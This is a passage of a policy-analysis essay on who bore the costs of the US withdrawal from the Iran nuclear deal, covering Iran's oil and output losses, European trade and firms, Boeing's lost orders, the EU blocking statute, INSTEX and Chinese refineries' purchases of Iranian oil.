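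Repeated exits may also cost more than the sum of single ones. Suppose a first exit raises the chance of diversification by 5 percentage points, and a second raises it by another 10 because other governments now expect a third. With *K* at 40 and *δ* at 0.9, only the first exit is worth making. Helfer's conjecture about reputation follows the same pattern.

Nobody has measured *q* or *K* for the United States. Anyone who thinks exit costs the country almost nothing has to believe that *q* is very small, that little of the chokepoint's value is at risk, or that the future matters very little.

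### Russian gas

Russia's gas trade with Europe is the strongest example of a state using up a chokepoint. But Russia cut off supplies rather than leaving a treaty, so the case is only indirect evidence about the cost of exit.

Before 2022, the pipelines of the Russian state gas company Gazprom gave Moscow political influence over Europe and provided a large part of the federal budget, according to *Russia's Gas Industry Is Dying a Slow But Occasionally Explosive Death* (Volubev, 2026), an opinion article in The Moscow Times. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves and cut Russian banks off from SWIFT. Moscow responded by cutting deliveries through Nord Stream 1, the pipeline under the Baltic Sea to Germany.

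European governments temporarily revived coal plants, bought more pipeline gas from Norway, imported liquefied natural gas (LNG) and built renewables faster. Russian fossil fuels met a fifth of the EU's energy consumption in 2022 and a twentieth in 2024. In January 2026, EU countries decided to ban Russian LNG from 1 January 2027 and pipeline gas from 1 November 2027, according to Monavista Daily's *Россия оказалась на четвёртом месте по импорту газа в ЕС* (2026). The International Energy Agency expects Russian deliveries to the EU to fall by 30 billion cubic metres in 2027, according to Kommersant's *В 2027 году Европа лишится 30 млрд куб. м российского газа* (2026).

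Gazprom could not simply sell the gas elsewhere, because its pipelines ran to Europe. *The Energy War* (2023), a paper on the US Army War College's website, estimated that replacement pipelines to China would take ten years to build. Volubev thinks the old model is gone for good and that Russia's plans for eastern pipelines and LNG are subject to limits it does not control.

Russia still supplied 17.4 per cent of the EU's gas imports by value from January to April 2026, second only to the United States, according to Monavista Daily's report of Eurostat figures. Most of this gas now comes by sea, according to an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik covered in *Russia Still Ranks Among Top EU Gas Suppliers Despite Pipeline Upset* (2026). In July, Euronews reported in *Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out* (2026) that total imports of Russian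 gas were rising. But buyers can replace a shipload of LNG more easily than pipeline gas, so these sales give Moscow less power than its pipeline sales did.

It is also unclear how much of Russia's loss resulted from its supply cuts. Europe had a strong reason to stop paying Russia once the invasion began, and might have phased out Russian gas even if Gazprom had delivered in full.

### Why the dollar may last longer

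People who think exit is nearly free can reply that a pipeline is much easier to replace than the dollar. Gas heats a house equally well whoever sells it, so a utility that has found another supplier can switch on its own. But a bank that wants to stop using dollars needs the banks it deals with to stop as well. Turner Ruggi points out in a 2024 essay on responses to economic coercion that the Chinese and Russian alternatives to SWIFT have struggled to attract users for this reason.

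Clayton and colleagues agree that rival systems are unlikely to replace the dollar, but they argue that even a modest alternative can take away much of Washington's power to coerce. The effect depends on who is under pressure. A state under heavy sanctions, such as Russia, mainly needs a payment channel that works. Total, by contrast, left Iran to protect its American financing and assets, which another way of paying Iran would not have protected. A small alternative to the dollar could therefore help the targets of American sanctions a good deal but do little for the European companies that left Iran in 2018.

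The pressure to diversify was also weaker after this exit. When Russia cut its gas deliveries, Europe had to find other gas before the winter. In 2018, European banks lost only their Iranian customers and kept their access to dollars. That gave Europe little reason to pay for a new payments system, so *q* may have been small after this one exit even if it would be large after several.

A 2025 commentary in Project Syndicate goes further than Clayton and colleagues and predicts that dependencies will "eventually" collapse once states exploit them, leaving everyone worse off. This prediction is hard to test because it gives no date. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations is more moderate. According to Small Wars Journal's summary in *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026), he wants the United States to keep using its chokepoints, but with discipline and in coordination with allies, because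 overuse could erode the foundations of American power.

### When the other side can hit back

In the model of Clayton and colleagues, only the hegemon can make threats, and it loses nothing by punishing a single small bank. On the counter-leverage view, this assumption matters most, as the earlier example shows. There, the chokepoint cut retaliation from 6 to 1, so the state gained 3 by leaving. If retaliation rises to 4 and nothing else changes, the gain disappears. Above 4, the state loses by leaving, even without delayed costs.

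Ruggi describes four ways a state can respond when another uses a chokepoint against it. It can retaliate, restore its access by smuggling or giving in, switch suppliers, or attack the network itself. Retaliation usually requires a chokepoint of one's own, so it is mostly open to strong states, although weaker ones could pool their resources. After the United States restricted exports of chip-making technology in 2022, China retaliated by cutting off American supplies of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need and that come mainly from Chinese mines.

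Retaliation can also be military. Ruggi cites the common explanation that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 because the United States had stopped selling it the oil it depended on. A state with a small economy may therefore have more power to retaliate than its trade alone would give it. Iran, for example, lies beside the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, tried to measure how much countries could hurt each other by ending trade. Using a model of 80 economies and 50 industries, they cut trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries in turn and calculated what share of its economic activity each side would lose. In the median pair, one country would lose more than four times as much as the other. In the model, the United States was the stronger side against all 79 partners. Canada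 or Mexico would lose about a tenth of its activity in a complete break with the United States, which would lose about 1 per cent or less.

A break between the United States and China would cost China about 1.4 per cent and the United States about 0.6 per cent. The United States would be in the stronger position, but the break would still be costly for it. The ratio of the two losses helps to predict which government would give way first, but the cost of leaving an agreement depends on the leaving state's own loss. A breakdown into 50 broad industries is also too coarse to show dependence on something like gallium, where a lot of production may rely on a small volume of trade.

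Bhattathiripad and Veetil also compared their estimates with past episodes of economic coercion. Pairs with extreme asymmetry make up 31 per cent of all pairs but 71 per cent of the episodes, and the state that started the coercion was the stronger side in 32 of 36 cases. This fits the idea that states avoid coercing those that can hurt them. But the pattern would look much the same if large economies simply did most of the coercing, because the larger economy is the stronger side in 94 per cent of all pairs. Six of the nine states that retaliated were the weaker side, so weakness does not guarantee that a target will not retaliate.

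Europe does not fit the counter-leverage view well. In 2018 it had a large market and many American companies it could threaten, but it did not use this leverage. Counter-leverage deters a state from leaving only if that state expects the other side to use it.

### Where the three views part

The nearly-free, delayed-cost and counter-leverage views lead to different answers on five points:

- Who paid for the 2018 exit. All three are consistent with heavy early losses for Iran and for European companies. They differ on whether American losses stayed small after that.
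- Whether others can block the pressure. If a blocking law, a payment channel outside the dollar or an order like China's, which tells companies not to comply with certain American sanctions, kept large firms trading with a target, Washington could no longer shift the cost so easily.
- Whether later harm counts. Iran's nuclear advances and the 2026 war would add far more to the American bill than lost aircraft sales, but only if the exit helped to cause them.
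- Whether weak states really pay more. If they also leave agreements at little cost, a chokepoint cannot be the main reason that exit was cheap for the United States.
- Whether chips resemble dollars. A chip is a product, and a country can stockpile it or learn to make it. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by spending more on research at home. On the other hand, advanced chips are much harder to copy than gas is to buy elsewhere, so control over them could last for years.

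## Who paid for the 2018 exit in its first two years

Between May 2018 and the end of 2020, Iran lost by far the most from the American exit. European exporters lost much less, and the United States lost hardly any trade. This order is clearer than the amounts because Iran stopped publishing figures for its oil exports, the pandemic reached it in February 2020, and much of what European companies lost was business they had only hoped to do.

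### Iran's oil exports

Iran exported more than 2.5 million barrels of oil a day in 2017 and less than 0.4 million in 2020, according to *Iran’s crude oil production fell to an almost 40-year low in 2020* (Peterson and Dunn, 2021), an analysis for the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

Iran's oil exports rose at first, peaking at about 2.7 million barrels a day in June 2018 (EIA, 2018), a month after Trump's announcement, probably because buyers were stocking up before the November deadline. By September exports were falling, before the oil sanctions had taken effect. In November, Washington exempted eight buyers, which slowed the decline, and Iran's production held at around 2.6 million barrels a day in early 2019.

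In April 2019 the United States refused to renew the exemptions, and they expired in May. Iran's oil production dropped to about 2.1 million barrels a day. Its exports stayed below 500,000 barrels a day for the rest of 2019 and most of 2020, according to ESMAP, a World Bank energy programme.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Market Effects from U.S. Economic Sanctions* (February 2020), Iran's oil exports fell by nearly 57 per cent between December 2011 and July 2012, a period covering the 2012 sanctions, which the EU had joined. They fell by about 80 per cent between April 2018 and October 2019, when the EU opposed the US sanctions. The second fall took longer, but Washington evidently did not need its allies' consent to cut Iran's oil sales.

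These figures miss some oil because they come largely from tracking ships, and several Iranian tankers switched off their transponders after May 2018. The Iran Primer found estimates for the last three months of 2020 ranging from 300,000 to 900,000 barrels a day. Even the highest estimate is little more than a third of Iran's 2017 exports.

At an assumed price of $60 a barrel, losing 2 million barrels a day costs about $44 billion a year. That is roughly a tenth of Iran's 2017 economy, which the World Bank put at $445 billion, according to Iran International's *World Bank Estimate Shows Iran's Economy Halved Since 2017*. Oil left in the ground can be sold later, so not all of this was a permanent loss, but the Iranian government did not have the money when it needed it.

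### Output, prices and the rial

In March 2018 the IMF (2018) expected Iran's economy to grow by 4.3 per cent in 2017/18, the Iranian year that began on 21 March 2017. The economy then shrank for two years in a row.

How much Iran's economy shrank depends on which official series is used. The World Bank's *Iran Economic Monitor* (2021) compares two from Iran's central bank. The older series shows a contraction of about 12 per cent over the two years, and the newer one shows just under 5 per cent. On the production side, the two differ most in the oil sector. An IMF estimate reported by Iran International, a contraction of 12.8 per cent over 2018 and 2019, is close to the older series. In October 2019 the IMF had forecast a fall of 9.5 per cent for that year alone, according to DW.

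Iran's GDP in current dollars fell by more than half, from $445 billion in 2017 to under $192 billion in 2020, but most of this drop reflects the collapse of the rial. Iranians earn and spend rials, so dollar GDP exaggerates the fall in output. Private consumption, a better measure of how households fared, contracted by 10.7 per cent over the three years to March 2021.

Inflation had fallen from 35 per cent in 2013 to about 9 per cent after the deal took effect, according to IMF data cited by The Iran Primer. Before the exit, IMF staff expected around 12 per cent for 2018/19. Inflation instead rose sharply, and by October 2019 the World Bank (2019) expected it to ease but stay above 20 per cent. The same IMF forecast already took account of a "recent depreciation" of the rial, so the currency's fall began shortly before the exit. Traders may have been anticipating Trump's decision, or the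 causes may have been domestic.

### Separating sanctions from mismanagement and the pandemic

The IMF and World Bank figures show what happened to Iran's economy, but not why. Iran had weak banks, costly subsidies and several official exchange rates well before 2018. Hassan Rouhani was president during both the growth of 2017/18 and the recession that followed, so bad management alone is unlikely to explain the sudden turn, though it could have deepened the recession.

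Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, tried to isolate the effect of sanctions. They counted articles about sanctions on Iran in six American and British newspapers, reasoning that newspapers publish more of them when sanctions are heavier. They built one measure from articles about imposing sanctions and another from articles about lifting them, scaled each from 0 to 1, and subtracted 0.4 times the second from the first. The index peaks at 1 in late 2011, when the UN, the United States and the EU were all tightening sanctions. It averages 0.14 from early 2015 to early 2018 and 0.56 from the second quarter of 2018 to the third quarter of 2020.

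They then estimated how Iran's quarterly growth responded to the index in the previous quarter, after allowing for oil prices, world growth and other global conditions. In the long run, a full point on the index goes with quarterly growth that is about 3.1 percentage points lower. For a whole year this gives

annual growth lost (percentage points) ≈ 4 × 3.1 × *s*

where *s* is the index. At its median since 1989, which is 0.16, the loss is about 2 points a year. Laudati and Pesaran conclude that without sanctions Iran could have grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year over three decades, compared with the 3 per cent it achieved.

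The paper gives no separate estimate for the period after 2018, but its formula yields a rough one. The loss is about 7 points a year at 0.56, compared with just under 2 points at 0.14. The exit would therefore have reduced Iran's growth by about 5 points a year, or 10 over two years. By March 2020, Iran's output was about 19 per cent lower on the older GDP series, and 12 per cent lower on the newer one, than if it had grown by 4 per cent in each of those years. Sanctions would account for about half of the first gap and most of the second. The statistical uncertainty is wide, from about 1 point a year to more than 9.

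Laudati and Pesaran acknowledge that this method cannot fully separate the effects of sanctions from those of mismanagement. If Tehran responded to sanctions with wasteful subsidies, the method counts the lost growth as an effect of sanctions. The effects of mistakes unconnected to sanctions mostly end up in the part of growth that the model leaves unexplained, which is large. Unexpected changes in sanctions explain only about 5 per cent of the swings in Iran's growth a year later. Losses after 2018 could still have been heavy, because the calculation follows a single shock, whereas the sanctions after the exit stayed in place.

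The index also depends on what editors found interesting. As a check, Laudati and Pesaran compared it with the number of Iranian entities that the US Treasury had under sanctions. They consider the correlation of 0.38 fairly good, but it leaves a lot of room for error.

A different method compares Iran with a "synthetic" Iran, a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble it before the sanctions. Laudati and Pesaran discuss a 2017 study by Gharehgozli that used 13 countries and found that the sanctions of 2011 to 2014 had lowered Iran's GDP by as much as 17 per cent. Such an estimate includes the effects of anything else that went wrong in Iran in those years. The method also needs a period without sanctions for comparison, which Iran has not had since 1979.

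The pandemic complicates the output figures less than one might expect. Iran confirmed its first cases in February 2020, a month before the two-year recession ended, and Laudati and Pesaran's growth data stop in the first quarter of that year. The economy grew by 3.4 per cent in 2020/21. The reasons the World Bank gives include light restrictions, little dependence on tourism, a partial recovery in oil and a low starting level.

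The pandemic matters more for oil and prices in 2020. Peterson and Dunn name both it and sanctions as causes of that year's low production, and border closures helped raise import prices. But Iran's oil exports had already fallen below 500,000 barrels a day by mid-2019, so the pandemic cannot explain most of the drop.

### Losses and gains inside Iran

Laudati and Pesaran also looked at how the burden fell within Iran, using data going back to 1989. At the median level of sanctions, manufacturing lost about 2.4 percentage points of growth a year and services 1.2, while farming was hardly affected. Women's participation in the labour force fell by about 3.8 per cent a year relative to other countries in the region, and men's by 0.5 per cent.

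Some Iranians gained, including domestic technology companies, which grew without American competitors. Laudati and Pesaran describe the Revolutionary Guards, who have stakes in oil, construction, telecoms and banking, as arguably a major beneficiary of the sanctions. This weakens Pompeo's case that leaving the deal was worth an economic loss because it would deny money to Iran's armed allies. The state had less money, but the Guards, who support those allies, may have gained a larger share of the economy.

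### European trade with Iran

EU trade with Iran grew from €7.7 billion in 2015 to €21 billion in 2017, according to DG Trésor's *Les échanges commerciaux entre l'Union européenne et l'Iran en 2018* (2019), a note from the French embassy in Tehran. Trade then fell by three-quarters in two years.

| Year | EU exports to Iran (€bn) | EU imports from Iran (€bn) | Total (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
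| 2017 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 21.0 |
| 2018 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 18.4 |
| 2019 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| 2020 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

The 2016 breakdown comes from Smith, and the 2019 figures come from Financial Tribune's *Iran-EU Trade Down 71.5%*, which used Eurostat data. The 2020 figures come from Otagh Iran Online's *Iran-EU trade stands at €4.24 billion in 2020* (2021) and exclude the United Kingdom, which had left the EU by then. Total trade for the same 27 countries was €4.9 billion in 2019, so trade fell by about 13 per cent in 2020. The European Commission's *EU-Iran agri-food trade* gives a slightly higher total for 2020, €4.5 billion.

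The EU and Iran traded €6.1 billion in 2013, when the EU was enforcing its own sanctions, according to *Europe's trade with Iran* (Yanatma, 2026). They traded less in 2019, even though the EU wanted the trade to continue.

Most of the decline was in oil. Petroleum products made up 87 per cent of EU purchases from Iran in 2018, so other purchases came to about €1.2 billion. In 2019 total EU purchases from Iran were only €0.7 billion. Italy and Greece were among the eight buyers with American exemptions until May 2019, but European refiners must have used them very little. Iran lost the income from these sales. The refiners had to buy oil elsewhere, possibly at some extra cost, but they did not lose €9 billion.

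Exports are a better guide to the sales European companies lost in Iran. If the EU had kept exporting €10.8 billion a year, it would have sold about €15 billion more between 2018 and 2020. Britain's departure from the EU makes this figure slightly too high, and the pandemic probably also reduced sales in 2020. Lost profits were much smaller than lost sales. At an illustrative profit margin of 10 per cent, they would have been about €1.5 billion over the three years.

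European exports to Iran fell partly because sellers or their banks withdrew, and partly because Iran, with little oil income and a weak currency, could afford less. The trade figures don't show how much of the fall was due to each cause, but American sanctions contributed to both.

### The companies that left

Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, compiled a list of European companies that stopped or cut back their business in Iran in the second and third quarters of 2018. By sector, the main ones were:

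| Sector | Companies |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas | Total |
| Cars | Daimler, Volkswagen, Renault |
| Aircraft makers | Airbus, ATR |
| Airlines | Air France, KLM, Lufthansa |
| Shipping | Maersk, Torm, Hapag-Lloyd |
| Banking and insurance | Commerzbank, Allianz, Munich Re |
| Engineering, chemicals and rail | Siemens, BASF, Herrenknecht, Dürr, Deutsche Bahn, Italy's FS |
| Telecoms and solar power | Deutsche Telekom, Quercus |

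Among the German companies, an insurer, a shipping line and a bank left in the second quarter, and the manufacturers that depended on such services followed in the third.

The effects on trade differed between sectors. EU sales of road vehicles to Iran fell by 43 per cent in 2018, to €544 million, according to DG Trésor, while sales of industrial machinery and its spare parts rose by 11 per cent. Some Iranian buyers may have ordered equipment before the deadlines.

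### The €38 billion estimate

Clingendael estimated that these departures cost "at least €38 billion in foregone profit and deals". Its table lists €33 billion for French companies, including Airbus, €1.6 billion for German companies and €3 billion for companies from other EU countries, a total of €37.6 billion.

The figure combines several kinds of loss. For French and German companies, the table counts "deals, investment and revenue", which are hard to add together. Investment is money a company would have spent, revenue is money it would have received before paying its costs, and a deal may be spread over many years.

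Airbus's order and Total's gas project probably make up much of Clingendael's estimate. Their combined published value was about $24 billion, or €20 billion at the exchange rate of the time, which is more than half of the estimate if Clingendael used the published values. But list prices overstate what Airbus would have been paid, and Total had hardly begun to spend. Both companies could also use their factories, engineers and capital for other customers.

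The deals might not have gone through even if the United States had stayed. Adebahr writes that by the time of Trump's election in November 2016, Iran's volatile business environment and the reluctance of European banks had already kept many companies from following through on their deals. Trump's promise to tear up the agreement then added to the uncertainty. If, for illustration, a deal worth €10 billion had a 50 per cent chance of surviving and a 10 per cent profit margin, the exit would have cost the company an expected €0.5 billion in profit, a twentieth of the deal's value.

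Estimates of forgone business are therefore weaker evidence than realised losses, because they rely on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. Realised losses show up in a company's accounts or in a fall in its existing sales. Clingendael's figure is still useful as a sign of what companies had planned, and its "at least" is reasonable in one respect, since small firms that made no public announcements are easy to miss. But the figure overlaps with the lost exports, so adding the two would count some business twice.

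### American losses

American companies had little trade with Iran to lose, because the deal left in place primary sanctions dating from 1987 on imports of Iranian oil and from 1995 on almost all other trade. In June 2018 the administration also limited or withdrew General License H, which had let American companies' foreign subsidiaries do business in Iran, according to ECFR's *Les sanctions américaines sur l’Iran*.

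The main loss was Boeing's $20 billion of Iranian orders, but Boeing had not started building the aircraft or given them production slots, according to Gray (2018) in *Why Boeing and Airbus Stand to Lose Billions of Dollars*. MEED, a Middle East business publication, understood that Boeing had never added the orders to its order book, so its backlog of 5,800 aircraft did not change. The 110 Iranian aircraft would have increased that backlog by less than 2 per cent.

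When Boeing signed the larger contract in December 2016, it said the sale would support nearly 100,000 American jobs (Gajanan, 2016). The exit probably destroyed few of them, because Boeing's factories had thousands of other aircraft to build. The contract was also at risk before Trump took office, because Republicans in Congress had tried to stop the sale in 2016, though President Obama had promised to veto their bill.

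Investors seem to have taken the same view. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Sanctions on Iran Cost Boeing, Airbus About $20 Billion Each* (2018) found that losing orders of that size had little effect on either manufacturer's share price. An aerospace analyst whom Gray quotes thought the new tension in the Middle East would help arms sales, so Boeing might even have gained in one respect.

The sanctions could have cost Americans more by raising oil prices. The Congressional Research Service estimated that they had affected about 1.7 million barrels of Iranian production a day, and warned that a shortfall of 1 to 2 per cent in world supply can cause sharp price movements. But it found that sanctions had generally not raised benchmark prices much by early 2020. The United States, Russia and others produced more, demand grew more slowly than expected, and the exemptions spread out the loss of Iranian oil.

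The United States produced 11 million barrels of oil a day in 2018, so a higher price would have raised American oil companies' earnings as well as drivers' fuel costs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the return of 1 to 2 million barrels of Iranian oil a day could lower prices enough to hurt American producers, so those companies had some reason to welcome the sanctions.

Enforcement took up US officials' time. They travelled abroad to warn companies, the Treasury had to list and investigate targets, and the law required a report on oil supplies every 60 days and a presidential decision on them every 180 days. Even if this work cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which is only a guess, the cost would have been small compared with the Iranian or European losses.

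### The three accounts together

| | Iran | European companies | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | Oil exports down from over 2.5 million barrels a day to under 0.5 million; output down 5–12% in two years | Exports to Iran down from €10.8bn in 2017 to €4.5bn in 2019 | Very little trade; officials' time |
| Rough size per year | $44bn of oil sales at $60 a barrel | €6bn of sales | Close to zero |
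| Forgone business or growth | Growth of perhaps 4% a year | At least €38bn over many years (Clingendael) | $20bn of aircraft at list price, or about $2.5bn a year |
| Main weakness of the figures | Hidden exports; two GDP series | List prices; deals that might have failed | Covers commerce only |

The yearly figure for Boeing assumes delivery of all the aircraft over eight years, as the IranAir contract provided. At that rate the United States lost sales worth about 0.01 per cent of its economy, even at list prices and with every order counted as certain. Iran lost oil sales worth about a tenth of its economy. No plausible correction to these figures would change how the three parties rank by loss, and the commercial evidence from the first two years strongly supports the claim that leaving cost the United States almost nothing.

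The trade figures support a broader version of the claim much less, because they cannot measure the main benefit the United States stood to lose. It had joined the deal to restrict Iran's nuclear programme. According to Clingendael, Iran kept observing the limits for a year after the American exit and began to step back from them only in May 2019. Any cost to American security would therefore have appeared towards the end of these two years or after them.

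The short period also makes exit look nearly free, because it leaves out any later costs. Governments that meant to rely less on the dollar would have needed years to do so, and the United States did not have to negotiate a new nuclear agreement with Iran before the end of 2020. Low American costs by then are consistent with both the view that exit is nearly free and the view that its costs come later.

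For Iran and the European exporters, however, two years is too short to show the full loss. According to Yanatma, EU trade with Iran was €3.7 billion in 2025, the lowest in two decades, and EU exports were less than €3 billion, down from €10.8 billion in the year before the American exit.

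## European and Chinese attempts to block US secondary sanctions

Iran's losses after May 2018 came mostly from companies in other countries that stopped trading with it. If their governments had kept the trade going, Iran would have lost less, and Washington would have had less power to shift the cost of its exit. The EU tried a blocking law and then a payments company, but neither worked. Small Chinese refineries kept buying large amounts of Iranian oil for years. In May 2026, the Chinese government ordered companies in China to disregard American sanctions on five refineries.

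### The EU's blocking law

In 1996 the US Congress threatened penalties against foreign companies that invested in the Iranian and Libyan energy industries. The EU responded with a law forbidding European companies to comply, and threatened to take the dispute to the World Trade Organization. According to *European Non-Proliferation Diplomacy in the Shadow of Secondary Sanctions* (Erästö 2020), a policy brief for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, these steps contributed to President Clinton's 1997 decision not to enforce the US law. In the following decade European governments came to share Washington's worries about Iran's nuclear programme and accepted US secondary sanctions.

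In June 2018 the European Commission added the reimposed US sanctions to the list of foreign laws covered by the EU's 1996 blocking statute. The change took effect on 7 August, just as the first wind-down period ended. The statute bans EU companies from complying with the listed sanctions without the Commission's permission, and requires them to report within 30 days if the sanctions affect their business. EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws. Companies that lose money because of the sanctions can sue for damages. For example, an Italian pump maker whose bank refused an Iranian payment because of the sanctions could, in principle, recover the loss from the bank.

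In guidance published with the updated law, the Commission said that companies remained free to start, continue or stop business in Iran as they saw fit. A company broke the law only if it left *because of* the sanctions. That motive was hard to prove because companies had plenty of other reasons to leave, such as Iran's collapsing currency, weak banks and customers who could no longer pay.

The penalties were also small. Each member state set its own, and Germany's maximum fine was €500,000. For a company that would lose €1 billion if the United States shut it out, paying that fine is worthwhile once the risk of exclusion passes 0.05 per cent, even if the fine is certain.

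Erästö writes that the Trump administration ignored the law, which showed that the EU had no effective way to enforce it. The EU had also extended the European Investment Bank's mandate to Iran as part of its response to the sanctions. But the bank, which is owned by the member states and borrows heavily on American markets, considered investing there too risky.

### Bank Melli's telephone lines

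The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the ban on 21 December 2021, in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*. Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank, bought telephone and internet services for its Hamburg branch from a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. The United States put the bank on its sanctions list on 5 November 2018. Eleven days later the subsidiary cancelled the contracts without giving a reason, and did the same to at least four other companies in Germany with Iranian links. Deutsche Telekom earned about half its turnover in the United States.

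Bank Melli sued Telekom, and a Hamburg appeal court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the blocking law. The judges held that the ban applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything, so a company that leaves only out of fear can break the law. They also held that a company may cancel a contract without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests at first sight, as Telekom's timing did, that the company was complying with American sanctions, it has to prove that it was not.

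The ruling therefore made it harder to pass off compliance as an ordinary business decision. A national court can annul a cancellation, but it must weigh this against the company's probable losses from keeping the customer and consider whether the company had asked the Commission for an exemption, which Telekom had not. A company with a large American business can argue that its losses would be disproportionate, so the ban is weakest for the companies that American threats affect most.

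The ruling also came more than three years after Total, Siemens and the others had left Iran. It may help Iranian customers already in the EU keep their telephone lines or bank accounts, but it offers much less to Iranian companies that wanted European investors, because it applies to the cancellation of existing contracts.

### How INSTEX was supposed to work

European governments also tried to remove the need for cross-border payments. In September 2018 they announced a trade instrument that would handle payments for Iran's exports, including oil. France, Germany and the United Kingdom set it up in Paris in January 2019 as the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), and Iran set up a counterpart, the Special Trade and Finance Instrument (STFI).

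The two companies were meant to match Iran's purchases from Europe with Europe's purchases from Iran. Suppose a German manufacturer sells dialysis machines worth €10 million to an Iranian hospital, and an Iranian grower sells pistachios of the same value to an Italian importer. Normally, the hospital's payment would go from Iran to Germany and the importer's from Italy to Iran, and each time a European bank would have to deal with an Iranian one. With INSTEX, the importer's €10 million goes to the German manufacturer and the hospital's money goes to the pistachio grower in rials, so both exporters get paid without any money crossing Iran's border.

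The difficulty comes when the two sides do not balance. If the Italian buys pistachios worth only €2 million, INSTEX can pay the German manufacturer only €2 million of the €10 million it is owed. In Iran, STFI is left holding the equivalent of €8 million in rials with no exporter to pay. Without a loan or some other source of euros,

largest share of EU exports that netting can cover = EU imports from Iran ÷ EU exports to Iran

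In 2017, the EU imported €10.1 billion from Iran and exported €10.8 billion, so netting could have covered 94 per cent of European exports. In 2019, with imports of €0.7 billion and exports of €4.5 billion, it could have covered about 16 per cent. Oil had made up most of Iran's sales to Europe, so American sanctions on oil also removed most of the euros that INSTEX needed.

By its launch, INSTEX's scope had narrowed from oil to food, medicine and medical devices, at least initially. American sanctions mostly allowed this trade, so INSTEX now addressed over-compliance with them. It completed its only transaction on 31 March 2020, fourteen months after its founding, when a German company exported blood treatment equipment to Iran. In March 2023 its shareholders, by then ten European states, decided to liquidate it.

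### Why INSTEX failed

Erästö, writing in August 2020, thought INSTEX could still work if it solved the trade imbalance. One possible source of money she described was Iranian oil revenue frozen in foreign banks, which could have paid European exporters. South Korea had already paid for a delivery of medicine this way, and Switzerland had negotiated a similar arrangement with Washington. But both channels needed OFAC's permission and gave the American government detailed information about the trade, which would have been difficult for INSTEX under EU data protection law. Another possible source was the $5 billion loan that Iran had requested from the International Monetary Fund during the pandemic, but the United States was trying to block it.

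The shortage of oil revenue explains why INSTEX could never have replaced normal trade, but not why it handled only one transaction. Even in 2020, EU companies bought about €600 million of goods from Iran, and a tenth of that would have paid for €60 million of medicine.

Fear of American penalties explains more. INSTEX belonged to several European states, and Erästö reasons that Washington would therefore have hesitated to sanction it. Sigal Mandelker, a senior US Treasury official, still warned its president in a May 2019 letter that the company could lose access to the US financial system if it broke American sanctions. INSTEX's customers had less protection. The German manufacturer in the example would still have needed a bank willing to accept money from trade with Iran.

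EU companies exported €3.6 billion of goods to Iran in 2020 without INSTEX, so many exporters must have found some way to be paid. Those with a savings bank willing to handle the payments had little reason to try a new and conspicuous channel, and the rest had probably already given up on Iran.

When the shareholders closed INSTEX in March 2023, they accused Iran of repeatedly blocking transactions for political reasons. Iran did have a motive, because it wanted oil sales and credit, and accepting a channel for medicine would have let European governments claim they had kept their side of the deal. It could also spend its few euros more freely outside INSTEX. But the shareholders had an interest in blaming Iran, and they were also angry about its crackdown on protesters and its supply of drones to Russia, so their account probably leaves out some of their own part in the failure.

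European governments were unwilling to fund INSTEX by having a state-owned company buy Iranian oil or by lending Iran money against future deliveries. In 2019 France proposed such a loan, a credit line of about $15 billion, but it sought Washington's agreement and never got it. Europe's unwillingness to fund INSTEX seems to me the most fundamental cause of its failure, because Iran had little reason to cooperate without oil revenue. By September 2025 the EU had stopped trying to protect trade with Iran and had restored its own sanctions.

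### The refineries that kept buying

Iran's oil exports partly recovered anyway, because China bought the oil. China imported about 1.4 million barrels of Iranian oil a day in 2025, roughly 90 per cent of Iran's exports, according to Gornall's (2026) Arab News analysis, *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?* That implies total exports of about 1.6 million barrels a day, four times the 2020 level and a little over 60 per cent of the 2017 level.

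Most of this oil goes to "teapots", independent Chinese refineries concentrated in Shandong province. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026), drawing on reporting by The New York Times, noted that China's three big state-controlled oil companies have extensive ties to Western banks and avoid Iranian crude. Many teapots do almost no international business, and observers think they pay for most of the oil in yuan or cryptocurrency. So although the Chinese government opposed the sanctions throughout, the companies with the most to lose in the United States left Iran, while those with the least to lose stayed. This is the pattern we would expect if Chinese companies made the same calculation that drove Total out of Iran.

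OFAC's *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026), an alert to banks, states that the teapots have used the American financial system for dollar transactions and have bought American technology. This differs from the previous account of their finances, but both can be true if the refineries use dollars for some of their business and yuan for Iranian oil. OFAC does not estimate how much of the trade was in dollars, and it had an interest in making banks nervous.

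The trade relies on concealment. According to OFAC, tankers transfer Iranian oil from ship to ship and report false positions, and sellers blend the oil with other crude or forge papers that label it "Malaysian blend". Front companies in Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates collect the payments. Iran pays for this concealment and must also sell at a discount because it has few other customers. A discount of $8 a barrel, for example, would cost it about $4 billion a year at 2025 volumes. China's purchases restored much of the oil income that Iran lost in 2019, but the discount gave Chinese refiners part of the gain.

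Weaker enforcement probably helped too. The Biden administration, which tried to revive the nuclear deal, enforced sanctions on Iranian oil less aggressively than Trump had. But Trump ordered a return to maximum pressure in February 2025, and China still took 1.4 million barrels a day that year.

### Beijing's first blocking order

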